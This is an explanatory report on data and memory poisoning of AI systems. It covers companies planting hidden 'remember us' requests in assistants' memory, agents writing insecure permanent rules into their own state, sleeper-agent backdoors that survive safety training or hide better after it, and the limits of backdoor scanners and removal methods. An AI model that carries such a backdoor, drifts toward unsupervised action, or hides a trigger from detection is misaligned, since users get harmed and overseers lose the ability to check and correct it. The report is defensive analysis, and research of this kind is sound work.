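Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary businesses were trying to plant favourable notes about themselves in the memory of people's AI assistants. Their websites offered buttons that appeared only to ask an assistant for a summary, but each button's hidden request also told the assistant to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. Over 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one was a security vendor. Free tools for making such buttons were already available and were advertised as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

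Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that gets onto a computer without clear consent and keeps promoting products. The comparison fits because a planted note could bias recommendations for months after a single click. But Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many assistants saved the notes or how much their recommendations changed. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot. Its examples of a ruined business and an unsafe children's game are hypothetical.

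Microsoft advises people to check their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Copilot also lets users turn memory off. This makes a planted memory one of the easiest forms of poisoning to undo, if the user thinks to look.

### Insecure defaults without an attacker

An assistant can also write bad notes on its own. Suppose a cook in a hurry tells the recipe assistant to order leeks without asking for confirmation. If the assistant records that this cook never wants to confirm purchases, it has turned a one-time request into a permanent rule. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) call this "unintended long-term state poisoning" in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*. The "state" is everything the agent keeps between sessions, including its notes, its profile of the user and its working instructions.

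The researchers built 350 test conversations by combining seven patterns of interaction, five kinds of assistance, two languages and five variants. One variant, with 70 conversations, contained no attack. Each of the other four added a single malicious item to otherwise similar conversations. GPT-5.4 wrote the conversations, and the researchers ran each one three times on OpenClaw with four models, resetting the agent's state each time.

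They then scored the changes to the agent's files. For each changed file, a set of rules rates three kinds of drift from 0 to 3: weaker permission checks (*A*), wider use of tools (*T*) and more action without supervision (*U*). The file's score is

*W* × (*A* + *T* + *U*) / 3

The weight *W* is 3 for core files such as long-term memory, 2 for profiles and 1 for short-term notes. The Harm Score is the sum over all changed files. If the note about the cook's purchases went into long-term memory and scored 3 for permissions, 0 for tools and 3 for supervision, it would add 3 × 6/3 = 6 points.

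| Model | No attack | One malicious item, average of four variants | One malicious item, worst variant | All conversations, with the proposed defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0.05 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.03 |

Conversations without an attack scored about as high as those with one. Both kinds contained routine talk, which probably produced most of the score. The small difference may mean that the malicious items often had little effect, rather than that ordinary chat is as dangerous as a successful attack. The conversations also weren't a random sample of daily life, since one of the seven patterns, for example, was about the gradual erosion of confirmation.

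To make the test more realistic, Xu and colleagues built another 50 conversations from real exchanges with chatbots. Scores were lower, but all four models still made risky changes to their files. The Harm Score measures what an agent wrote down, and the study did not measure how often those notes led to a harmful action. In a check on 40 changes, the scoring rules caught 87% of the changes that most human reviewers considered risky, but often flagged changes that reviewers thought minor.

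The proposed remedy, StateGuard, compares the agent's files before and after each interaction. Other language models review every change and undo those that look dangerous. In the best version, three models voted using criteria written for this problem, which cut the average Harm Score to between 0.03 and 0.14. Those criteria covered the same three kinds of drift as the score, so a large drop is unsurprising. But three models told only to look for future harm in general also did well, with scores between 0.02 and 0.47.

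The best version also undid 49% to 61% of the harmless changes. Xu and colleagues consider this acceptable for a cautious system. Many users might not, since an assistant that forgets half of what it should remember loses much of the benefit of memory. The researchers also suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead of deleting them, which seems better if the questions are rare enough that people still read them.

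### Learning during a conversation

Test-time learning adjusts a model's parameters while people use it. In one form, each conversation has its own adapter, which the service updates on the user's messages and discards at the end. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that such updates raised harmful compliance by an average of 13 percentage points across four open models, counting one answer per request. Screening messages before each update flagged every attack. One detector of unsafe adaptation missed every successful attack on one of the models.

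Because the service discards the adapter, the change disappears without anyone having to find it. It also doesn't reach other users, whereas it could if the developer retrained the model on pooled user feedback.

### Whether "poisoning" is the right word

A planted note or document does not count as poisoning under Li and colleagues' strict test, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Security researchers often use the word more broadly. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies "knowledge poisoning" to malicious content in both document collections and memories. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers stored memories and long chat threads. A poisoned thread has no effect after it ends, but MITRE notes in *Thread* that it can affect several people if they share it.

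Another option is to call all of this prompt injection. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the security nonprofit OWASP, describes a flaw in the coding agent Claude Code as "persistent prompt injection", although OWASP's list of risks puts such cases under "Memory & Context Poisoning". In O'Flaherty (2026), *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, the security analyst David Kasabji distinguishes memory poisoning from prompt injection by how long the effect lasts. Dash and colleagues add that a planted memory may contain only a false fact and no instruction.

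The strict definition counts an attack on a conversation's adapter as data poisoning, even though its effect may vanish within the hour, but excludes a false note in memory that misleads someone for a year. This is odd, because the note is worse for the person using the assistant. "Memory poisoning" and "retrieval poisoning" are therefore reasonable names, as long as nobody takes them to mean that the model itself has changed.

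The term "unintended poisoning" is harder to defend, because nobody in Xu and colleagues' routine conversations tries to corrupt anything, just as nobody set out to make GPT-4o sycophantic. The researchers also use "drift", which describes the problem more accurately.

Whether the parameters have changed matters most for repairs, because poison in them has no separate entry that anyone can find and delete.

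## Finding and removing poison after training

Backdoors are hard to find by testing how a model behaves, because the tester usually doesn't know the trigger. If one request in a million contains it, a test of 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of missing it. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² different five-token triggers.

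### Backdoors that survived safety training

Hubinger and colleagues made this problem widely known in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training backdoors into models and then trying to remove them with standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the request mentioned one year and vulnerable code when it mentioned the next. Another answered normally until a certain tag appeared, then repeated a hostile sentence.

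The researchers tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning on good answers and by reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless ones. They also tried adversarial training, in which software searches for requests that make a model misbehave and training penalises the misbehaviour. The backdoors survived all three methods. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

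*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, says training likely fails to remove the backdoor because the model makes no mistakes to correct when the trigger is absent. The same likely reason applies to backdoors from pretraining.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes experiments that trained the hostile-sentence backdoor into Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters. The backdoor initially worked 100% of the time in every model. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the voice of a pirate. They also varied how the models had learned the backdoor, including the optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes). In some versions, the normal answers in the training data came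 from a model that had first written out its reasoning, which the researchers then deleted.

| Parameters | Optimiser | Answers written after reasoning | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Adam | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Adam | No | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | SOAP | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Adam | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
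| 8 billion | Adam | No | Still there | Still there |

Training the models to talk like pirates only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. In some runs on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued, which the researchers couldn't explain or predict. The training was also aggressive enough to lower the models' scores on general tests, though the researchers expect further training to recover most of the loss.

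They conclude that robust backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. Their table only partly supports this, since ordinary fine-tuning failed on four of the five models, and few developers would think to try pirate-themed training. But the same ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three sets of models trained by other people, with little loss of ability.

Model size alone doesn't determine whether a backdoor persists either. The paper *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, and a 2026 blog post with the same title reports that small models lost theirs almost instantly. Yet the most persistent backdoor in the table was in a model with 8 billion parameters.

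Clean fine-tuning worked better on the software agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. The researchers fine-tuned three backdoored models on 5,000 clean recordings of programming work and tested each model once on each of 100 cases. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning on clean tasks, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. In a version of the test where the trigger appeared as early as possible, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, a difference small enough to be chance. More fine-tuning on the same recordings weakened the backdoor further in the 7-billion-parameter model but didn't eliminate it.

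The customer-service backdoor that Boisvert and colleagues tested remained almost intact after training on just as many clean examples, so the amount of clean data doesn't reliably show whether a backdoor is gone.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. The scanner tries to recover the trigger itself, using the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training data. The backdoored models in the study had memorised the poisoned examples especially well. When the researchers gave them only the standard text that comes before a user's message, the models often wrote out a poisoned example, including the trigger.

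The scanner collects 510 of these outputs and picks out pieces of text that recur, which reduces an impossible search to a short list of candidates. It then puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score. In simplified form:

score(*x*) = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*L*

- *A* is how much attention the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate. In backdoored models, the parts of a trigger attend mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them.
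- *H* is entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. It equals −Σ *p* log *p* over all possible tokens, where *p* is a token's probability, so it is zero when the model is certain. A trigger that always produces the same sentence removes nearly all uncertainty.
- *L* measures how likely the model still finds the answer it would have given without the candidate.

All three should be low for a real trigger. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each counts. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any drastically changes the model's answers.

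A defender doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed sentence (88%) and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close. The researchers also ran ICLScan, an earlier scanner, on 36 of the backdoored models. ICLScan found 13 of them and the new scanner found 31, even though ICLScan had to be given the planted behaviour in advance. Another scanner, BAIT,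 had detection rates of 43% to 92% on three groups of models and didn't finish within 24 hours on the fourth group.

These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms among them. A much lower rate would still matter to a large model library. If 10 of a library's 10,000 models had backdoors, a scanner that detects 88% of them would find about nine, but with a 1% false-alarm rate it would also flag about 100 clean models.

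The researchers ran the clean models only through the test for fixed sentences. In one of the five successes with insecure code, the recovered "trigger" was a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the real one. It at least doubled the rate of insecure code, so the researchers counted it as a variant of the trigger. They didn't check whether a fragment like that might have the same effect on a clean model.

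The researchers' claim that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour is only partly right. The search for triggers doesn't need that knowledge, but they used different weights and a different final check for each of the two behaviours. The check for fixed sentences looks for nearly identical answers to unrelated questions, and the check for insecure code uses a program that finds vulnerabilities. A backdoor that leaked files would need another check.

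The models the team trained also learned their backdoors from fine-tuning sets in which half the examples were poisoned. A model would probably memorise 250 poisoned documents in a huge pretraining corpus less thoroughly, which would make them harder to extract.

Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model that a company offers only as a service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it may miss triggers that someone planted as a fingerprint to identify the model. According to the paper, the scanner mainly targets fixed triggers, and an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

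Triggers that depend on meaning seem to be much harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak a trigger that consisted of talking obsessively about a fictional series. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output wouldn't have activated it. This tested the scanner's premise without running the full scanner, but it suggests that there may be little to extract when the trigger isn't a fixed piece of text. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to work backwards from the planted behaviour to triggers of this kind, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

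### Signs inside the model

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger may still be able to catch the backdoor as it activates. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes predicted when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, even when their training examples gave no hint of the trigger. It also warns that the signal might be missing in other model families, or in a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade a known probe. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm either, as Kumar and Sahaym found with their document filter.

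Detecting a trigger and responding to it can be separate processes inside a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Their internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the response. Disabling certain other features did suppress the language switch. A defender who finds the part of a model that reacts to a trigger may therefore still not know how to disable the backdoor.

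Some scanners flag too many clean models to be of much practical use. In the first test reported in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored" and all five clean ones "suspicious". The labels separated the two groups, but the scanner cleared none of the models, so a company using it to choose a checkpoint would have had no cleared model to download.

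In nearly all of these tests, researchers planted the backdoors themselves, usually by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues investigated whether this makes hidden behaviours unrealistically easy to find, and concluded that the difficulty depends strongly on the training method. Laboratory detection rates may therefore overstate how reliably researchers can find backdoors that enter a model some other way.

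### What it costs to remove poison

The most thorough remedy is to remove the poisoned data and retrain the model. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), calls retraining on verified clean data the most reliable option. It is also the most expensive. Retraining the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 would mean repeating up to 47 days of pretraining and then all the post-training.

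Retraining is possible only for someone who has the original data and can find the poison in it, which rules out anyone who only downloaded the finished model. A filter that missed the poisoned documents the first time will probably miss them again. Recovering a trigger helps most here, because the developer can then search the whole corpus for it.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint keeps the training done before the poison, but loses any legitimate improvements made since the checkpoint. If the poison was in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, the team could go back to the pretrained checkpoint and lose at most 9 of the 56 days of training. Going back can be quick if the previous version is still available. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day.

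If the poison is in pretraining data, going back to an earlier checkpoint may preserve very little of the training run. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the model will on average reach the first one after 1/251 of the run, or 0.4%. A completely clean checkpoint would have to come from before that point. A later one might be good enough, since Souly and colleagues' models didn't learn the backdoor from 100 documents. A model would on average reach the hundredth of 250 about 40% of the way through the run. The developer would still have to remove the poison from the remaining data and check that nothing had survived. Choosing the right checkpoint also requires a record of the order in which the model read its training data.

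Further training on clean data takes much less compute and requires only the model and some trustworthy examples, so people who download checkpoints can do it too. But the results are unpredictable and hard to check without the trigger.

Unlearning means training a model to drop a particular behaviour. This is straightforward if the developer knows the trigger. To fix the recipe assistant, for example, the developer could train it on requests that mention a red kettle, paired with recipes without turnips. A developer who doesn't know the trigger needs a less direct method.

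Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a method in which the defender first plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, such as adding parsley whenever a cook mentions a blue plate. The defender then trains the parsley habit away and hopes that the attacker's turnip habit goes with it. The researchers tried many pairs of backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model set up as an agent.

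Planting the defender's backdoor was enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In others, the original trigger started to produce the defender's behaviour. Training away the defender's backdoor then removed most of the original backdoors that had survived. When the researchers did this by training the agent to carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, compared with 14 of 18 when they trained it to point out the trigger and refuse. Training the agent to carry on also reduced its success at ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points.

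Backdoors were harder to remove when several were planted together. When a model contained two to four, the first step removed only about 36% of them. The full procedure still removed 19 of 21, without the defender knowing any of the original triggers.

These are the best removal results so far for an unknown trigger, but they come from a single small model. Huang and colleagues also found traces inside the repaired model suggesting that it still detected the original trigger. This is a concern because the backdoors in the pirate experiment came back after they seemed to be gone.

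*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training, improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

| Remedy | What someone must have or have saved | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the data and retrain | The original data, the training code and a way to identify the poison | Up to the whole training run | A filter may miss the poison again |
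| Return to an earlier checkpoint | A checkpoint from before the poison and a record of when the model read which data | All training since that checkpoint | Saves little if the poison arrived early |
| Train further on clean data | The model and clean examples | Usually a small fraction of the original training | Unpredictable; the backdoor may remain or return |
| Unlearn the backdoor | The model and the trigger, or a method that works without it | A short training run and some loss of ability | Traces of the backdoor may remain |

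### Known cases and the argument from national security

Hershkovitz argues in his April 2026 memorandum that governments should treat data poisoning as a strategic threat. Armies, intelligence agencies and public services build on datasets and models they don't control, so an enemy could influence a secret system by poisoning a public one that it depends on. A single poisoned model could spread into many agencies at once. Even a suspicion of poisoning could do damage if commanders slowed their decisions or abandoned useful tools.

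He is most concerned about backdoors that stay dormant until a crisis. Their triggers might be a marking on enemy vehicles or a kind of radio interference that occurs only in war, so peacetime tests would never include them. Hershkovitz adds that this weakens deterrence, because a government can't threaten to punish an attack it hasn't noticed. INSS recommends assuming that some poisoning will occur and preparing to work with systems that may be unreliable.

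The argument about dependence is convincing and holds even if no attack has happened yet. The evidence that attacks are already happening is weaker. Hershkovitz presents four "real-world" cases, but two are research demonstrations. In one, Carlini and colleagues studied web-scale datasets but didn't poison any data that others used. The other is a 2018 experiment on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Poisoned data changed the recommended dose for three quarters of patients by an average of 93%, but no patient received a wrong dose.

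The remaining two cases are Tay, which may have learned little of its abuse from users, and the Pravda network. Hershkovitz's claim that the Pravda operation "successfully poisons AI training data" goes beyond the published evidence. None of the four cases involves a backdoor with a hidden trigger in a major language model.

There also seems to be no reliable count of poisoning attacks in general. *Data poisoning*, a page by the security company Vectra AI, reports that none of the surveys and analysts' reports it checked gave a figure for how often such attacks happen.

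How much the lack of a known case shows depends on how likely people are to find one. Suppose that *n* major models have backdoors, and that each has an independent chance *d* of being found and made public. The chance that the public knows of none is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If five models have backdoors and *d* is 5%, there is a 77% chance of no known case. If *d* is 50%, the chance is only 3%. Nobody knows the value of *d*, but it could well be low, because outsiders can't run Microsoft's scanner on closed models, the scanner works best on simple backdoors, and a company that found a backdoor might not announce it.

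Hershkovitz goes further and writes that at realistic poison rates many leading detectors do little better than random guessing. The study he cites was about models that write code. His claim is too sweeping for detection in general, since Microsoft's scanner found many planted backdoors, though those came from much higher poison rates.

The lack of known cases is better evidence against some attacks than others. A crude backdoor in a popular chatbot would be hard to keep secret, because millions of people type unusual things into it every day and part of a trigger can be enough to activate it. A backdoor that someone uses repeatedly also leaves victims and records. A narrow backdoor held in reserve for a war would leave neither, so the lack of known cases is almost no evidence against it. But a threat that leaves no evidence could also seem serious no matter how rare it was.

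Developers could make the silence more informative by scanning their own models and publishing the results, along with how many planted test backdoors the same scan caught. Outsiders could then estimate *d* instead of guessing.

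## Why security has to start before development

A developer who finds poison in a finished model has few good ways to remove it, so security agencies advise planning for it before the model is built. In June 2023 Lindy Cameron, then head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against treating security in AI systems as an afterthought (NCSC, *UK develops new global guidelines for AI security*). That November the NCSC, the US agency CISA and agencies from 16 other countries published joint advice, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. It covers all types of AI system (CISA, 2023), including a shop's support assistant as well as a frontier model.

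### The argument and how far it goes

The case for early security rests on four claims:

1. Some poison survives later training.
2. Tests on a finished model can miss it.
3. A developer can record where data came from only while collecting it.
4. Going back to an earlier version works only if someone kept a clean one.

If all four are true, the argument goes, a developer has to settle security before development begins.

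There is good evidence that some poison survives later training, but it doesn't show that most does. Backdoors in pretraining data survived clean post-training in several experiments, while a planted preference without a trigger mostly faded. Vassilev and colleagues describe similar fading in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and send the changes to a central server. Most backdoors planted this way disappear unless the attacker's devices take part regularly. A developer can't know in advance which poison will fade, so relying on later training to clean a model is risky.

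There is also good evidence that tests can miss poison, and a theoretical reason to expect it. Research summarised by Vassilev and colleagues shows that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data without assuming something about the attack. Suppose the recipe assistant recommends extra butter whenever a cook mentions a grandmother. Someone may have planted that habit, or the model may have learned it from thousands of honest family recipes. A record of where the recipes came from could help determine which happened.

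A developer can trace the origins of some data after collecting it, for example by finding the same page in a dated web archive. But web pages change or disappear, as has happened with image datasets that store links instead of the images themselves. And if a company stores ratings without noting which account sent them, it probably can't recover that information later.

The claim about going back is true almost by definition. A developer with no clean checkpoint can still retrain from scratch, but retraining depends even more on good records.

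Together, the four claims show that a developer has to make some security decisions before collecting data, but not that all security has to be in place by then. The table lists nine controls and what a developer loses by starting each one late.

| Control | When it has to start | Cost of starting late |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted sources | Before collection | The model may already have learned from unwanted sources |
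| List of who can write to each source | Before collection | Nobody may be able to identify past contributors |
| Hashes and signatures | When each file arrives | No proof that older files are unchanged |
| Separation of duties | Before anyone approves data | Someone has to check old approvals again |
| Filtering | Before each training run | The model has already learned from the bad data |
| Tests across the pipeline | Before the first training stage | No earlier results for comparison, unless checkpoints exist |
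| Limits on each user's influence | Before the first training on user data | A few users may already have shaped the model |
| Review before release | Before the first retrained release | The public has already used an unreviewed model |
| Saved checkpoints | From the first training run | There may be no clean version to go back to |

Several of these measures can start late without much harm. A company that has released three retrained models without review can still review the fourth. A developer can also restrict a model at any time, for example by removing an agent's permission to delete files. But a developer who didn't save a checkpoint before last year's training can't go back and save one now.

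Early plans can also go out of date. A developer in 2023 couldn't have written a filter for subliminal learning, which researchers described in 2025. A record of which model wrote each training example would still have helped, because the developer could have kept it without predicting the attack.

### Controls on collecting data

The developer starts by deciding which sources to permit. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends authoritative sources where possible. It advises organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use such data for now. For those that do use it, the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites.

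That rule would help against a single hijacked page but not against a network like Pravda, whose owner can publish the same article on hundreds of sites. The developer would need to count independent owners before deduplication removes the copies. No list of permitted sources guarantees clean data, because strangers can write on many reputable sites.

The developer needs a list of who can write to each data source. Journalists write a news site's articles, but readers may be able to add comments. A set of chatbot conversations contains text from users and from whichever model answered them. If another model wrote the training examples, the list should name that model and the model it was built from. The list shows who could have added poison, but not whether anyone did or whether 50 accounts belong to one person.

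**Hashes** then show whether a file has changed, and **digital signatures** show who approved it. The NSA guidance recommends signing the original data, having each person who revises it sign the revision, and keeping the history in a log that people can add to but not edit. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and looks for changes.

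A valid signature doesn't prove that the contents are harmless. If a supplier signs a poisoned dataset, the signature check will still pass. The NSA guidance gives a similar warning about content credentials, which are signed labels recording the origin and editing history of a picture or other media. They give context but can't establish whether the content is true.

**Separation of duties** means that no single person can add data, approve it and start training on it. Rando and Tramèr's attack on preference data relied on the lack of this separation. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires separate environments for development and tuning, where people and programs have only the access they need. Separating duties makes it harder for one dishonest employee to poison a model, but it doesn't stop two employees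 who cooperate, or poison that an honest reviewer can't recognise.

### Controls on training

**Filtering** comes next because it needs data. But the developer should decide early to keep the raw data as well as the filtered set, so that a better filter can search the raw data later. According to Vassilev and colleagues, filters work better when poison makes up a fairly large share of the data, and worse against stealthy attacks.

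An early method tests each example by training with and without it, and discards the example if it lowers accuracy. This suits a spam filter facing an attack that lowers its overall accuracy. It would probably miss a backdoor, which leaves accuracy on ordinary cases unchanged. Testing every document this way would also be far too slow for a language model.

The NSA guidance calls filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" and says suppliers should ideally provide test results showing how well their filters work. It also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poison, although this did little against backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

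**Tests across the whole pipeline** are meant to catch problems that appear only when stages combine, such as the two-stage backdoors that Sanderson and colleagues studied. Developers should therefore test after every stage, keep the results, and test the finished system with the tools it will use. The ETSI standard also requires developers to run their own evaluations of any released model they plan to use, rather than rely on the publisher's results. A model that passes every test may still be poisoned.

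**Limits on any one user's influence** matter if the model learns from the public. The simplest is to cap how many ratings count from each account. ETSI also mentions limiting how fast outsiders can send requests, so they can't overwhelm a system's defences and poison it quickly.

Differential privacy gives a more formal limit. Researchers developed it to protect personal data, and it usually works by adding random noise during training so that one person's records barely affect the result. Suppose that without the attacker's data, training has a chance *P* of producing a model with some unwanted behaviour. If the attacker controls *k* users' data, the chance is at most

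*P* × e^(*k*ε)

where ε is a number that the developer chooses, and a smaller ε means more noise. With *P* = 1% and ε = 0.1, one user can raise the chance to at most 1.1%. Ten users can raise it to 2.7%, and forty to about 55%. The guarantee is strong against one person with one account and weak against a coordinated group. Vassilev and colleagues add that the method can reduce accuracy, so each developer has to weigh that against the protection.

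Another approach splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and uses the models' most common answer. A poisoned example can then affect only one model. If 70 of 100 models give one answer and 30 give another, an attacker would have to change at least 20 models' answers to produce a tie, which takes at least 20 poisoned examples. This suits a program that sorts support requests into categories. It would be much less suitable for a large language model, since each of the 100 models would have only a hundredth of the data to learn from.

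### Controls on release and recovery

**Review before release** is the last chance to stop a retrained model from reaching users. The NSA guidance advises repeating verification whenever new data or user feedback is added to a model, and applying the same security standards to that feedback as to other training data. A release cycle as fast as Cursor's leaves time mainly for automatic tests, so someone has to decide in advance which results will block a release and who can override the block.

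ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version and testing it as one. But a system that changes slightly every day might never have a major update. If a rule allows each release to score up to one point lower than the last, the score could fall 20 points over 20 releases without breaking the rule. Reviewers should therefore compare each release with a fixed early version as well as with its predecessor.

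They also shouldn't rule out an attack because a change is gradual. The NSA guidance suggests that slow changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. That may be a fair rule for crude attacks, but not for the slow, steady kind that Hu and Duan found so hard to counter.

The number of **saved checkpoints** a developer needs depends on how often it retrains and how quickly it finds problems. Suppose poison enters in one release, and staff have a 20% chance of noticing it during each release period. If the developer keeps the *k* versions before the current one, the chance that they all contain the poison by the time anyone notices is

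0.8ᵏ

That is about 26% with six saved versions and about 7% with twelve. Keeping the version from before any training on user data removes this risk, unless that version was already poisoned. Twelve saved versions of a model with 8 billion parameters would fit on an ordinary laptop, since each takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

A saved checkpoint may already be poisoned, so the developer still has to work out which version came before the poison. A technique called poison forensics may help. According to Vassilev and colleagues, it traces an attack noticed in the deployed model back to the training examples responsible. That works only if the developer still has those examples.

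### A support assistant that learns from ratings

Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances plans an assistant to answer customers' questions. The assistant will start from a downloaded checkpoint. Customers will rate its answers thumbs up or thumbs down. The company expects about 2,000 ratings a month and will retrain the assistant on them monthly.

Before collecting any ratings, the company has to decide what they are allowed to change. It decides that they may affect the assistant's tone and clarity but not facts such as warranty terms or safety instructions. The assistant will look up those facts in company documents, and two employees will have to approve any edit to the documents. The model could still misstate what it reads, but staff can check its answers against the documents.

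Next the company decides who can rate answers and how often. It accepts one rating per support case, only from accounts that have placed an order, and counts at most three ratings per account each month. The company can't separate asking from judging, because the customer who asks the question also rates the answer. Instead, an employee who doesn't work on training judges a random sample of 100 answers each month without seeing the customers' ratings. Large differences between the employee's judgments and the customers' ratings would be a reason to investigate.

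Each stored rating needs the question, the exact answer, the date, the model version and a code for the account. The company keeps the key that links codes to names in a separate system, so the training team doesn't see who the customers are. It also tells customers that it will use their conversations for training, as the ETSI standard requires.

The company then has to choose where each month's training starts. Starting from the latest release is quicker because the model only learns from the new ratings. Starting from the original checkpoint means training on all the approved ratings every time, but if the company deletes a bad rating, the next model will never have learned from it. With only 2,000 new ratings a month, starting from the original is practical.

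Staff write 300 test questions with checked answers and keep them out of the training data. The head of customer support, who gains nothing from a quick release, can block any new version. The company keeps the original checkpoint permanently and each monthly release for at least a year.

In the sixth month, a support worker notices that the assistant keeps recommending one brand of descaler. The team searches the 10,000 ratings from the first five months and finds 120 thumbs up on answers that name the brand. Ninety of these came from accounts opened in the same week. The team restores an earlier release that passes a new test about descalers, removes everything those accounts rated, and retrains from the original checkpoint.

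If the company had stored only answers and their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, it could have removed the 120 ratings in favor of the descaler, but it couldn't have found out what else the accounts that submitted them had promoted. If each month's training had started from the previously released model, deleting the ratings wouldn't have removed their effect on the model.

Some decisions could have waited. In month six, the company could buy software for spotting suspicious accounts and run it on all the old ratings, because those ratings were stored with account codes. It could also tighten the assistant's permissions at any time. But these plans wouldn't solve every problem with ratings. If honest customers prefer an assistant that promises generous refunds, their ratings will train it to promise them, and the records will show nothing suspicious.

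### What the law requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, security must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs.

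Article 15 sets goals and leaves the methods largely open. It mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but doesn't specify hashes, records of data sources or saved checkpoints. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and likely difficulties in putting it into practice.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The amended law also lets the Commission limit some of the duties where product law already gives equal protection.

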